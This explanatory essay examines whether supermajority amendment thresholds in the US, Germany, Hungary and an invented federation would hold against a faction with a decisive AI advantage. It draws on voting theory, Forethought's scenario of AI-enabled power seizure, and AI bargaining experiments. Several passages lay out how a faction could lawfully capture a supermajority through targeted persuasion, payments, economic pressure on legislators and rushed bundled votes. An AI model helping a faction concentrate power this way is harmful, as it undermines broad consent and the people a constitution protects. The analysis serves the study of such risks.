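# Whether supermajority thresholds can withstand actors holding decisive AI advantages

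## Amendment thresholds and what an AI advantage would change

A constitution is the body of rules that sets up a state's institutions, divides power among them and ranks above ordinary law. Nearly every written constitution contains an amendment rule, a procedure for changing it that is usually harder than passing a statute. Amendment rules commonly set a supermajority threshold, a required share of votes above one half, such as two thirds of a parliament or three quarters of a federation's states. Some countries also require ratification, a second approval by another body or at a later time, before an adopted amendment takes effect. Each threshold determines the size of the blocking minority, the smallest group that can stop an amendment by refusing to approve it.

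Supermajority thresholds for constitutional amendments developed when a faction had to persuade and organise with human labour, and its rivals could hire much the same labour. A faction here is any group acting together to change the constitution in its own interest, whether a party, a government, a company or an alliance of these. It has a decisive AI advantage if its lead in AI is so large that rivals cannot match what it does with AI in persuasion, organisation, money or coordination. Such an advantage would end the rough parity between factions. People disagree about whether supermajority thresholds would still protect a society in that case, and the answer depends a good deal on the threshold.

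### Three amendment rules

The United States, Germany and Hungary all require a two-thirds legislative vote to amend their constitutions, but they differ widely in how many separate bodies can block an amendment. The figures below assume that every seat is filled and every member votes.

| Country | What an amendment needs | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 67 of 100 senators and 290 of 435 representatives, then 38 of 50 states | 34 senators, or 146 representatives, or 13 states |
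| Germany | 420 of 630 members of the Bundestag and 46 of 69 votes in the Bundesrat | 211 members, or 24 Bundesrat votes |
| Hungary | 133 of 199 members of the National Assembly | 67 members |

The American numbers for passage come from Annenberg Classroom's *Article V*, a teaching guide to the part of the US constitution that governs amendment. Ratification by 38 states is harder than that number suggests. A state legislature ratifies by an up-or-down vote in each chamber, and every state except Nebraska has two chambers, according to *Amending the U.S. Constitution*, a guide by the National Conference of State Legislatures. When Congress sends an amendment to the legislatures, as it nearly always has, supporters must therefore win at least 75 chamber votes, while opponents can block it by holding just 13 chambers, each in a different state. Neither the president nor a governor can veto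 an amendment. A convention called for by 34 states can also propose amendments, but according to the National Archives' *Constitutional Amendment Process*, none of the 27 amendments so far began that way.

Germany amends its constitution without ratification by the state parliaments. Article 79 of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* requires two thirds of the Bundestag, the elected parliament, and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, where the governments of the sixteen federal states (the Länder) sit. Each Land has between three and six votes and must cast them as a block. The four largest have six each, so their governments can together block an amendment. The Länder also hold their elections on different dates, so a party that wins a sweeping national victory may still face a Bundesrat made up of governments that voters chose years earlier. The Basic Law itself was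 ratified by the parliaments of more than two thirds of the participating Länder in May 1949.

In Hungary, one vote in one chamber is enough to amend the constitution. Article S, in the Hungarian Ministry of Justice's *The Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2025), requires two thirds of all members of the National Assembly, and the same majority can replace the whole constitution. The president of the republic must then sign within five days. A president who suspects a breach of procedure can refer the amendment to the Constitutional Court, but neither the president nor the court can reject it for its content. In August 2026, the court rejected challenges to two new amendments, ruling that it may review only how parliament adopted them, according to Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Politics in Action* (2026).

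Those amendments show how much one chamber can do. The new centre-right party Tisza holds 141 of the 199 seats, according to Uitz (2026), in *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy*, eight more than it needs. In July 2026 parliament passed the Seventeenth Amendment by 139 votes to six while the former governing party, Fidesz, boycotted the session, as reported by Spike (2026), in *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president*. The boycott changed nothing in the arithmetic. Because the rule counts all members, an absent member has the same effect as a vote against, and the absent and the opposed together came to 60, seven short of a blocking minority. (For a cardinal law, a kind of Hungarian statute that needs two thirds of the members present, a boycott actually lowers the bar: with 145 members in the room, 97 votes are enough.)

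The amendment removed President Tamás Sulyok, introduced an age limit that ended the terms of four of the fifteen Constitutional Court judges, and barred anyone with twelve years in parliament from standing again. Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, accept that there were grounds to remove the president but object to the bar on long-serving members, which falls mostly on the opposition. They add that Tisza could easily adopt an entirely new constitution with the votes it has. The government has promised a broader process. According to Gábor (2026), in *Így készül az új alkotmány*, a draft law from December 2026 would create a forty-member preparatory body with seats for the opposition, civil organisations and universities, but the body could not make decisions and the government would write the final text. The amendment rule does not require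 restraint, so any restraint is the majority's own choice.

The fraction of votes required to amend a constitution is a poor guide to how much protection a country has. In Hungary, a faction can win all 133 votes it needs in a single election. In the United States, it needs support in both houses of Congress and then in dozens of state chambers, and different electorates choose these bodies at different times.

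### What the number stands for

A supermajority threshold uses votes as a proxy for broad consent. According to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, the double supermajority in the United States exists to create deliberation and stability and to "restrain factions and special interests". These purposes all depend on the inference that if two thirds of a parliament or three quarters of the states accept a change, people well outside the group that proposed it have accepted it too. The inference holds only if legislators represent their voters, the voters knew roughly what they were supporting, and nobody got the votes by payment or threat.

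The officials who count the votes do not check how those votes were obtained, so a vote that a faction obtained by illegitimate means looks the same on paper as any other. When an American state ratifies an amendment, National Archives staff check the document for an authenticating signature and for "facial legal sufficiency", meaning that it looks valid on its face. The Archivist does not judge the substance, and the resulting certificate is final. Hungary's court is in much the same position because it reviews only procedure.

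Doubts about the inference date back to the drafting of the American rule. GPO's *Mode of Amendment* (2017), part of an annotated edition of the constitution, records that some delegates at the convention of 1787 worried about a draft under which two thirds of the states could have a convention called. They feared that those states might subvert the rest. This could happen even with an honest count, because enough states could agree among themselves to act against the others.

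In the sense that matters for AI, an amendment rule withstands a faction if the faction cannot reach the required number of votes without broad consent. If a party uses superior AI to find a reform that three quarters of the country would welcome, explains it well and wins the vote, the rule has not failed, because the consent is there. But if the country is divided and the party is ten votes short, it might find ten legislators with debts and use those debts to get their votes. The rule would then have failed completely, because the party reached the same number without broad consent.

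Persuasion is hard to classify because it can produce real agreement or only the appearance of it. One workable test is whether the people who make up the supermajority would still vote for the amendment if they knew what the faction was doing and could refuse without penalty. Nobody could apply this test to every voter, but it distinguishes a good argument from a lie tailored to the listener's weaknesses.

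A supermajority threshold can also fail to ensure broad voter support with no AI involved. Electoral systems often give the largest party a seat bonus, which is a larger share of seats than its share of votes. In *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, Sadurski (2026) objects that Tisza's two thirds of the seats in Hungary are misleading because they rest on little more than half the vote. Where the bonus is large, a faction with better AI needs that advantage only to close the remaining gap to the threshold.

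### Lawful capture and force

A faction with a decisive AI advantage could try to win the required supermajority in several ways. It could work out what would persuade each group of voters or each legislator, and make those arguments on a scale that no human staff could manage. It could campaign more effectively by choosing better candidates, finding the districts where a few thousand votes decide a seat, and getting its supporters to the polls. If AI had made it rich, it could promise investment to a region or threaten to withdraw it. It could also build a coalition by searching for the package of concessions that brings in just enough small parties or states, and keeping track of who has promised what. Legislators and states have always bargained like this, but AI might let one side explore many more bargains before the other notices that talks are under way.

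Not all of this is legal. A side payment is a benefit, such as money, office or immunity, that a decision-maker receives for a vote. Offering a ministry may be ordinary politics, while paying cash may be a crime. But an amendment passed with bribed votes has still gone through the amendment rule. Capture, meaning a faction's control of a body whose consent is supposed to be independent, differs from a coup because the faction still needs that body's consent.

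Raising the threshold does not protect against force, because a junta can suspend a constitution with a three-quarters rule as easily as one with a two-thirds rule. Article C of Hungary's Fundamental Law forbids anyone to acquire power by force and gives everyone the right and the duty to resist by lawful means. The effect of such a clause depends on how many people would act on it, which no voting procedure can determine.

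Lawful amendment and the seizure of power overlap somewhat. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, deals mostly with seizures of power, for example through loyal military robots. But it also lists "identifying legal vulnerabilities in constitutional safeguards", a use of AI that is entirely lawful. The prospect of force also affects the lawful route, because a vote against an amendment has an effect only if the amendment's proponents accept defeat, or if soldiers and officials refuse to help them impose it anyway. If AI removes rulers' need for supporters, as Forethought argues it could, a faction that falls short of the threshold has less reason to accept the result.

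### What AI can do in late 2026

AI systems can now do a large part of the desk work of a political campaign. The leading models work as agents that can plan a task, carry it out using software, and check the result, working for hours with little supervision. One operator can run many copies at once. They can go through a legislator's whole voting record, draft amendments and legal opinions, and write a different letter to every voter in a district. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, noted that AI models did little better than guessing on hard science questions in early 2023 but had overtaken doctoral-level experts by the time of writing. They also pointed out that many institutions keep rigid schedules while technology speeds up. This matters in practice for constitutional amendments. Hungary's government, for example, gave the public five days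 to comment on the Seventeenth Amendment, which is ample time for a team of AI agents but very little for a citizens' group without one.

It is harder to judge how close this comes to a decisive advantage. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that its scenarios required AI far more capable than the systems of that time, and better than top human experts at strategic planning and persuasion. AI has moved closer to that level since, fastest in fields like mathematics and software, where a computer can check the answer. Political strategy can't be checked this way, and skill at proofs is weak evidence of skill at splitting a coalition. Access matters as much as ability, and several companies sell strong models to anyone who pays, so both sides of an amendment fight can normally rent similar help. A faction would gain a decisive lead only from something its rivals could not buy, such as a stronger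 model that a developer keeps in-house, far more computing power, or the state's own data on its citizens. AI developers and governments, separately or together, are therefore more likely to gain such a lead than an ordinary opposition party.

### Five positions

Some argue that high thresholds hold because a faction has to win every vote the rule requires, while its opponents need only one blocking minority. Others think a faction with a decisive AI advantage can reach the threshold lawfully, following the procedure without obtaining meaningful consent. A third view is that the number matters little by itself, since an amendment rule binds only while power is spread widely enough for the rest of society to deter a breach. A fourth is that high thresholds protect whoever wins first, because a faction that reaches the threshold once can write its privileges into the constitution, and everyone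 else then needs a supermajority to remove them. Others would replace the single count with a requirement for consent from several bodies that a faction would struggle to capture together, with enough delay between approvals for its opponents to catch up.

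## The case that high thresholds hold

An amendment that needs more votes usually needs more kinds of people to agree, and defenders of high thresholds think a single interest will rarely be able to supply them all. The classic source for this argument is *Federalist No. 10*, a newspaper essay of November 1787 in which James Madison urged New Yorkers to accept the new American constitution. He argued that a large republic holds more parties and interests than a small one, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppressing everyone else. Even where such a motive exists, he thought, people scattered over a wide territory find it hard to discover their own strength and act together.

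Madison was writing about the size of a country, but defenders extend his point to thresholds, because a rule that demands three quarters of the states also forces a faction to look for allies far from home. AI could remove much of the first obstacle Madison described, the difficulty of acting together, since software can find sympathisers in every district and coordinate them. But it does not remove the second, the difference in people's interests. A wheat farmer and a dock worker still want different things, and an amendment that enriches one group at the expense of the others still needs votes from the others. *Federalist 51*, published in February 1788, adds that the means of defence must be "commensurate to the danger of attack", a principle that makes stronger factions a reason for higher thresholds.

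In *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock (1962) turned this intuition into a calculation by dividing the costs of collective decisions in two. External costs fall on a person through the actions of others, as when a majority has its own streets repaired at everyone's expense. Decision-making costs are the time and bargaining it takes to reach agreement. If a rule requires a share k of the votes, external costs E(k) fall as k rises and reach zero at unanimity, because nobody can be outvoted. As the Fraser Institute's *The Essential James Buchanan* (2023) explains, unanimity is the political equivalent of a market exchange, which goes ahead only if every party agrees. But decision-making costs D(k) rise with k, steeply near unanimity, because each of the last few holdouts can demand concessions. The best rule is the k at which E(k) + D(k) is smallest. Where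 a bad decision could seriously harm the losers, as with basic rights, that k may be well above one half.

A decisive AI advantage would raise external costs, since a faction could do more harm with the amendments it won. AI might also lower decision costs by making negotiation quick and cheap. Both changes favour a higher threshold, though the second does so only if legislators and citizens also have AI to bargain for them.

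In *Originalism and the Good Constitution*, the American law professors John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport defend supermajority rules for the quality of their results. They argue that a strict supermajority process suits constitutional provisions as majority rule suits ordinary laws. A provision that will bind people for generations should start with wide agreement, and a proposer who must win over part of the other side has to drop the most partisan features. According to the Claremont Review of Books' *A review of Originalism and the Good Constitution*, they use a utilitarian standard, by which a good provision is the one that best satisfies people's preferences. In McGinnis, Rappaport and Erler's *A CRB Discussion on Originalism and the Constitution*, McGinnis and Rappaport claim only that the process makes good provisions more likely, not that whatever a supermajority enacts is good.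 Even that depends on who can vote. Ratification in 1787–88 needed no votes from women or from nearly all black Americans, and the resulting constitution protected slavery.

There is also a formal objection to supermajority rules, based on May's theorem that only simple majority rule meets four conditions on group decisions. Rappaport, in Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules*, picks out two of them: a rule should treat all voters alike, and it should treat both outcomes alike. Supermajority rules meet the first condition but not the second, because they favour the status quo. Defenders want them to, because people who lose a vote on a good amendment can try again, while the victims of a bad one may need a supermajority of their own to remove it.

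### The arithmetic of the gap

Suppose a faction has the support of a share s of voters and needs a share q. If it keeps all its supporters, it must convert a fraction (q − s)/(1 − s) of its opponents.

| Support at the start | Opponents to convert for two thirds | Opponents to convert for three quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 44% | 58% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 60% | 17% | 38% |

A faction with half the country behind it must persuade a third of the other half to reach two thirds. Its opponents can lose some votes and still block it, because they need only a little over one third of the total.

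The faction also has to win over people who are more reluctant. Kwiek (2012), in *Repeated Voting with Complete Information*, models a committee that keeps voting until one of two options gets the required supermajority, with each delay leaving members worse off. In this model, the median voter decides the outcome under simple majority, but a supermajority rule shifts that power to voters with more extreme views. A high threshold lets a determined minority hold out, even though a simple majority vote would give its desperate objection no more weight than a mild preference.

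*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that can pay to shift public opinion. It assumes that the cost rises faster than the distance moved, since winning a few people is much easier than changing a whole society. If the cost grows with the square of the distance, for instance, a faction that starts at 40 per cent pays about seven times as much to reach two thirds as to reach one half. That is a real barrier, but if AI cut the price of persuasion to a seventh, the faction could reach two thirds for about what one half used to cost. It can also target the opponents who care least, while the defenders have to guess who those are.

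### Leading a legislature by a chain of votes

A faction that controls the order of proposals may be able to win without changing anyone's mind. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three voters. The status quo is S, the faction's goal is F, and A and B are two intermediate proposals.

| Voter | Order of preference, best first |
|---|---|
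| First | S, F, B, A |
| Second | B, A, S, F |
| Third | A, S, F, B |

The faction first proposes A, which beats S with the votes of the second and third voters. It then proposes B, which beats A with the votes of the first and second. Finally, it proposes F, which beats B with the votes of the first and third. The committee has moved from S to F in three honest votes, although every member prefers S to F.

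This is not a rare case. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, the political scientist Richard McKelvey (1979) proved, under weak assumptions about what voters want, that when proposals differ on more than one dimension, such as taxes and defence, a chain of majority votes can lead from almost any proposal to almost any other. In principle, whoever sets the agenda under simple majority rule can therefore get the body to adopt almost any proposal.

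Moving policy far from the centre through a series of votes is harder in practice than in theory, because the agenda-setter must know every voter's preferences and the voters must judge each proposal without asking what comes next. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) adds a geometric limit. It uses a map of voters' ideal positions, on which a median line is any line with no more than half the voters on either side. The smallest circle that touches every median line is called the yolk. If its radius is r, a chain of k votes can move policy at most 2kr further from the yolk's centre than it began. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small in most electorates, so moving policy far outward would take very many votes, with large swings from side to side. AI could work out the voters' preferences and calculate the route, but it could not enlarge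 the yolk without changing what the voters want.

### Why the theory points to 64 per cent

A higher threshold can rule out such journeys. In *Aggregation and Social Choice*, Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) proved that under a 64 per cent majority rule, no proposal can defeat the mean voter's favourite. The mean voter is an imaginary person whose position on each issue is the average of everyone's.

The theorem needs conditions, which Crès and Ünver (2005), in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models*, summarise. The voters' ideal positions must fill a convex region, one without holes or dents, and their density must be "σ-concave", which roughly means a single hump with no separate clusters. In the simplest version, each voter also prefers whichever proposal lies closer to their own position. If voters are spread evenly over a region with d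 dimensions, the largest share that any proposal can win against the mean voter's favourite is

1 − (d/(d+1))^d

The required majority is 50 per cent for one dimension, 55.6 per cent for two, 57.8 per cent for three and 61.4 per cent for ten. It stays below 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2 per cent, for any number of dimensions. Caplin and Nalebuff round this limit up to 64 per cent.

Voters choose the nearer of two competing proposals, so a flat boundary halfway between the proposals separates the two groups of voters. The mathematician Branko Grünbaum proved that when a flat cut divides a convex body, the piece containing the centre of gravity has at least 1/e of the volume, or 36.8 per cent. *Approximating a convex body by a polytope using the epsilon-net theorem* (2017) restates the theorem. The mean voter sits at the centre of gravity, so at least 36.8 per cent of voters are always on the mean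 voter's side of the boundary, which is enough to block the other proposal under a 64 per cent rule.

This severely restricts a faction whose AI is expert at setting agendas. Suppose an amendment wins two thirds of the votes. The losing side then has at most one third, which is less than 36.8 per cent, so the mean voter cannot be on it. Every amendment that passes must therefore bring the constitution closer to the mean voter's position, and no sequence of amendments can return to an earlier constitution or move to an extreme. Even with perfect planning, the faction could choose only the route towards the centre. A three-fifths rule, which some countries use, is below the 63.2 per cent ceiling and gives no such guarantee when there are many issues.

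The guarantee also fails when voters form blocs. In the committee of three, each winning proposal had two votes out of three, so the same chain would succeed under a two-thirds rule. Crès and Ünver describe the general worst case, which the economist Joseph Greenberg identified. If there are d dimensions and d + 1 equal blocs that all want different things, d of the blocs can always agree on a change. Three blocs can therefore defeat a two-thirds rule when there are two dimensions, and four blocs can defeat a three-quarters rule when there are three. Crès and Ünver doubt that politics often looks like this, because ideology ties issues together. They cite research on the US Congress in which two dimensions explained more than 80 per cent of the variation in votes in all but one Congress. But two dimensions are enough for three equal blocs to defeat a two-thirds rule, and a parliament of disciplined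 parties resembles a few blocs more than a smooth spread of opinion with a single peak.

Votes on how to divide money are a version of the worst case, because every legislator's ideal is to receive everything, which makes each one a bloc of one. Ali and colleagues show that an agenda-setter can then get its favourite outcome even if voters foresee every later move. If the chamber has n voters and an amendment needs q of them, this happens within n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up, because in each round the setter can take from members whose votes it does not need. In a chamber of 99, the setter succeeds within three rounds if 66 votes are required and within five if 75 are required. Only a rule that gives some individual a veto prevents this.

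Defenders can answer that the setter in the model has two unusual privileges, the sole right to make proposals and a fixed last round. Ali and colleagues point to earlier models in which negotiations could go on indefinitely and the chance to reopen every deal severely limited the setter's power. Constitutions rarely set a final date for amendment. Still, a governing majority that controls the parliamentary timetable can come close to having both privileges by keeping rival proposals off the floor and insisting on a deadline.

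### When voters move, and move together

All these theorems assume that voters' preferences are fixed. If AI changes what people want, the mean voter's position moves too, and two thirds of a country may sincerely approve an amendment they would have rejected a year before. Experiments are needed to measure how far AI can do this. Defenders of high thresholds reply that the shift in opinion must last through the whole amendment procedure, while rivals use AI to push the other way.

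Kunievsky's model gives that reply mixed support. Under simple majority rule, a single elite that is unsure which policy it will want next does best to keep opinion close to an even split, because a small push can then tip it either way. An evenly split public is far from a two-thirds majority. When two opposed elites alternate in power, each also has a reason to push opinion to a point from which the other cannot easily bring it back, and opinion at such a point is more united. Competition in persuasion could therefore preserve the division that blocks amendments or produce the large majorities that pass them.

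The case also assumes that no single cause moves all the voters at once. Suppose 100 legislators each have an even chance of supporting an amendment. If they decide independently, the chance of at least 51 votes is 46 per cent, while the chance of at least 67 is about one in 2,300. If a single cause makes them all vote the same way, the chance is one half under either rule, so the higher threshold gives no extra protection. That cause could be a terrorist attack, a convincing forgery, or advice from one AI system that most of them consult. *Federalist 51* warns that the rights of a minority are insecure when a common interest unites the majority. Madison's answer was that a large country contains a variety of interests. This has some force here, because a shared alarm does not give people the same stake in an amendment. But frightened legislators may vote before they have worked out what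 their stakes are.

A faction can also win a supermajority of seats without a supermajority of votes. If an electoral system turns 54 per cent of the votes into two thirds of the seats, a faction with half the voters behind it needs to convert only 8 per cent of its opponents, rather than the 33 per cent it would need if seats matched votes. Defenders of high thresholds blame the electoral system and would make it more proportional, or add a second body that voters choose differently. That is a reasonable remedy, but in proposing it they concede that a two-thirds rule for seats is no more demanding than the elections that fill them.

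If rivals have AI too, they may be able to block the faction without matching its capabilities, because they need to hold only a little over a third of the votes. A weaker model may be good enough to find the trap in a draft amendment or show voters where a series of proposals is heading. Foresight helps a great deal if the whole agenda is fixed in advance. Feld and colleagues show that the setter can then move policy at most 4r further from the centre, however many votes it schedules. Foresight does not help in the model with money, where the voters already foresee everything and lack only the power to make counter-proposals. A faction that is itself a developer or a government might also be able to cut its rivals off from the AI models they rent.

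## The case that a faction can reach the threshold lawfully

To get from half the country to two thirds by persuasion alone, a faction would have to convert a third of its opponents. People who doubt that high thresholds hold think this is the wrong sum. An amendment goes through several stages, and a faction that falls short at one of them can make up the difference at the next. Their argument runs as follows:

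1. AI-assisted persuasion and turnout work raise the faction's vote by a few points.
2. The electoral system enlarges that gain when it turns votes into seats.
3. Payments and pressure bring over the few legislators the faction still lacks.
4. Coordination carries the amendment through ratification.

If all four premises are true, a faction that starts below half the vote can complete an amendment without breaking the law. Forethought describes a similar scenario, in which a head of state with sole access to the best AI wins landslide elections through finely tuned messages. The scenario later includes a cyberattack falsely blamed on a foreign power, but its opening steps require no crime. It is an illustration and does not show how likely such a sequence is.

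The argument depends on small advantages multiplying across stages. Suppose a faction has a 30 per cent chance of success at each of the four stages, and AI doubles each chance to 60 per cent. Its chance of completing all four rises sixteenfold, from 0.8 per cent to 13 per cent. The faction still fails about seven times in eight, and two more stages at 60 per cent would cut its chances to under 5 per cent. These figures treat the stages as independent, which probably understates the danger. Legislators will be easier to win over after a party wins a landslide, because they will expect that party to hand out jobs for years.

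### An amendment in an invented federation

A hypothetical federation has 10 million eligible voters, a parliament of 300 seats and twelve regions. An amendment needs 200 votes in parliament and then ratification by eight regional assemblies, which cannot alter the text. A party wants the power to appoint all judges and the election commission. The party has the support of 45 per cent of eligible voters, and turnout is usually 70 per cent among both supporters and opponents.

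If the party's AI-run campaign wins over 300,000 opponents, about one in eighteen, and raises turnout among its supporters to 73 per cent (both gains are guesses), the party gets 3.50 million votes against 3.64 million for everyone else, or 49 per cent of the vote.

The electoral system favours the largest party. At 45 per cent of the vote, the party would have won 162 seats. Each further point adds six, so 49 per cent gives it 186, and it needs 14 more legislators to reach the threshold instead of 38.

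A regional party with 4 per cent of the vote and nine seats wants a guaranteed share of tax revenue for its home region, and the draft amendment provides one. Five members of other parties agree, one at a time, to support the amendment. Two become ministers and one gets a new hospital for the district. The other two learn that the largest employer in their towns, whose owner is close to the governing party, may build its next factory elsewhere. The amendment passes by 200 votes to 100.

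The party already governs five regions. Three more ratify because the text has offered each of them something since the first draft: the revenue guarantee, a clause on fishing rights and protection for a minority language. The amendment takes effect two years after the election. The two parties behind it together won 53 per cent of the vote, and many of their voters cared about fishing or taxes and had no view on judges.

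| One change to the story | Result |
|---|---|
| The party gains no votes and stays at 45 per cent | 176 votes, 24 short |
| Each party's seats match its share of the vote | 164 votes, 36 short |
| Parliament needs three quarters | 200 votes, 25 short |
| The regional party refuses | 191 votes, 9 short |
| Nine regions must ratify | One region short |

Any of these changes would have stopped the amendment, since the party had no votes to spare. But a party that is nine votes or one region short can look for another partner. Proportional seats would have been the surest single change, because they would have left the largest gap, 36 legislators, and halved the value of every further point the campaign gained. To close that gap, the party would have had to split one of its main opponents, which is much harder than finding five members willing to trade their votes.

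### Logrolling and bundling

The regional party and the three regions joined for reasons unrelated to judges. Political scientists call this kind of trade logrolling, in which a legislator supports something mildly unwelcome in return for something they badly want. Bundling puts the traded items into a single text, so members must accept or reject them together.

A bundle of proposals can leave everyone better off. For example, three groups might each have a proposal that benefits that group by 5 and harms each of the other two by 2. Each proposal fails alone by two votes to one, but if all three go into one bill, every group gains 5 and loses 4.

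With more groups, a coalition can use the same method to gain at the expense of those it leaves out. Suppose there are nine equal groups and six must agree to an amendment. Six groups each add a clause that benefits them by 6 and leaves each of the other eight worse off by 1. Each coalition member gains 6 from its own clause and loses 5 through its partners' clauses, for a net gain of 1. The three groups outside the coalition lose 6 each. The amendment passes with two thirds in favor, even though it leaves the nine groups 12 worse off in total.

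A higher threshold narrows the range of harmful clauses that such bundles can pass. If q groups must agree, a sponsor gains from the deal only if its own clause is worth more than q − 1 to it, because it also bears the losses from q − 1 other clauses. In this example, a clause does net harm if it is worth less than 8 to its sponsor. A six-group rule therefore allows harmful clauses worth between 5 and 8, a seven-group rule allows those worth between 6 and 8, and a unanimity rule allows none. Moving from two thirds to three quarters helps, but a faction can still find harmful clauses worth between 6 and 8.

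Large coalitions are very hard to put together, which normally protects the outsiders. With 20 blocs and a requirement for 14, there are 38,760 possible minimum coalitions, and 20 optional clauses make about a million possible packages. Human negotiators look at a tiny fraction of these and tend to start with people they know. They also have to find out what each bloc really wants, which is difficult because a bloc that admits how much it wants a railway will get nothing else. The last partner to join can demand most of the gains from the whole deal. Partners also have to trust one another if one side gets its reward before the other.

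AI could reduce several of these obstacles. A model can estimate what each member values from voting records, speeches, donors and the economy of the member's district. Software can test millions of packages against those estimates, and a language model can turn the best ones into legal text and revise them overnight when somebody changes position. The search also weakens the last partner's bargaining power, because the faction can point to another bloc that would complete the coalition in return for smaller concessions. Bundling addresses the trust problem, since all the clauses take effect together. In the invented federation, the estimates matter most for ratification. The regions cannot change the text, so the faction has to know what they will want before it sends the text to parliament.

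The excluded groups can respond effectively if they learn of the deal in time. In the nine-group example, they stand to lose 18 in total, while the six partners stand to gain only 6, or 1 each. The excluded groups could therefore offer one partner more than 1 to leave and still lose far less than 18. Coalitions that gain at outsiders' expense are unstable for this reason. The faction's best protection is to hold the vote soon after the partners agree, which gives the outsiders little time to work out their losses and agree on a counter-offer. Some constitutions also limit each amendment to one subject. This breaks up the bundle and brings back the problem of trust, though somebody still has to decide what counts as one subject.

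### AI as a negotiator and drafter

Research on AI negotiation is still some way from modelling a constitutional amendment. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Fuad Ali, 2026) reports the most relevant experiments, in which one language model played three representatives, each told to get the best result for its own group. One representative chose the final offer and all three voted on it. Twelve games in which the groups' interests conflicted were each run twice under majority voting and twice under unanimity. Majority voting passed 15 of 24 offers, all of which left one group worse off. Unanimity passed only two of 24, both of which helped every group. This fits the theory of bundles, in which the proposer leaves somebody out when the rule allows it.

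In the same experiments, AI had mixed results as a coalition builder. In 60 further games under unanimity, the representative facing a loss always began by asking for a plan that would benefit all three groups. In one game, its plan would have given them 51, 58 and 60 points. The proposer instead offered 77, 33 and 71, the second group vetoed it, and the talks failed, leaving the groups with 41, 42 and 42. When the proposer could see how many groups gained under each plan, agreements that helped everyone rose from 6 to 31 of 60. That is a large improvement from a simple aid, but two of the four plans on the menu helped everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have offered such a plan about as often. Both models in the study are also much weaker than the best ones of late 2026.

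In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) trained versions of a language model on the 2019 manifestos of three Flemish parties that went on to govern together, then had the models negotiate 22 policy areas over four rounds. About 46 per cent of the resulting clauses matched the real coalition agreement at least in part, but only 10 per cent matched fully. About 29 per cent had no source in any manifesto, and most of those were invented. Clauses that merged different parties' demands matched the real agreement slightly more often than clauses that kept one party's demand intact, so the models had some ability to find plausible trades. They did worst on finance and the budget, where about 1 per cent of clauses matched fully, a serious weakness in a tool for assembling packages because many packages depend on money. Some matches may also be recalled from training data,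 because the underlying model is several years newer than the agreement.

Predicting how legislators will vote looks easier. Van Mulders and colleagues cite a system that predicted 91.8 per cent of individual votes correctly, although party discipline probably makes most of those votes easy to guess. The members a faction needs to understand are the few who might break with their party.

PoliCon is a test, built from 2,225 European Parliament records, in which models draft texts meant to attract agreement. Without special training, the models lean towards the dominant party's position. This would suit a faction that is already the largest party, but the texts might put off the partners it needs. An AI judge, not legislators, scored the texts. Another system produces compromises that are mathematically guaranteed to improve on the status quo, but it leaves out ideology.

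Most of this work involves very few parties. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) points out that experiments with two or three agents cannot show how larger coalitions form. Ratification in the United States takes dozens of chamber votes, so this work offers little evidence about whether AI could coordinate a campaign on that scale. It does support the more modest claim that AI can already prepare options for human negotiators who know which ones to discard.

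### Gaps in the safeguards

A supermajority threshold depends on many smaller rules that an ordinary majority can often change, such as district boundaries, the parliamentary timetable, the procedure for replacing an absent member, and the time limit for ratification. A faction short of votes may be able to change one of these instead. To find the weak points, its lawyers must compare the constitution with thousands of statutes, standing orders and court rulings. AI agents can do this cheaply and repeat it for every new draft. Forethought adds that governments rarely use many of their legal powers because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour would remove that limit.

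Opponents can run the same search and find the same gap, but if closing it requires a new law, the majority that benefits from the gap has to vote for it.

American redistricting shows how much a majority can do within the law. Aziz Huq, a constitutional scholar at the University of Chicago, told Gultasli in *The US Supreme Court Has Created the Conditions for Democratic Backsliding* that both parties have redrawn districts until almost all of them are safe for one side. This helps whoever draws the map, but it weakens the second premise in the United States. When few districts are close, a small gain in votes changes few seats, and the minority party's safe districts help it keep a blocking minority in the House of Representatives. Huq also thinks federal attempts to take over elections face very high transaction costs, because states and localities run the elections. AI might lower those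 costs by handling thousands of local procedures at once, but it would not give the federal government legal authority over them.

### Whether rivals would have the same AI

The main objection to the whole argument is that both sides will have AI, so the faction's gains may cancel out at each stage.

Evidence from 2026 on public models supports this objection. In the spring, the top models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of one another on the research group Epoch AI's general capability index. That is roughly half the average gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI put the open models about four months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had reached a level that a public closed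 model had passed 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind.

Other measures suggest a longer lag. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap in hacking ability that was wider than Epoch AI's general figure. Nobody has a comparable measure for political strategy. The private benchmarks may be the better guide to it, because its results are hard to score.

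Open-weight models are also hard to take away from a faction's opponents. Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*), so an opposition party with its own copy does not depend on a company's goodwill. The party still has to pay for computers to run the model, which can be expensive. In August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices (Liberty, 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*). A campaign that equipped 500 people at $600 a day would spend $30 million in 100 days. Two parties with the same model can therefore be very unequal if one can afford to run ten times as many copies.

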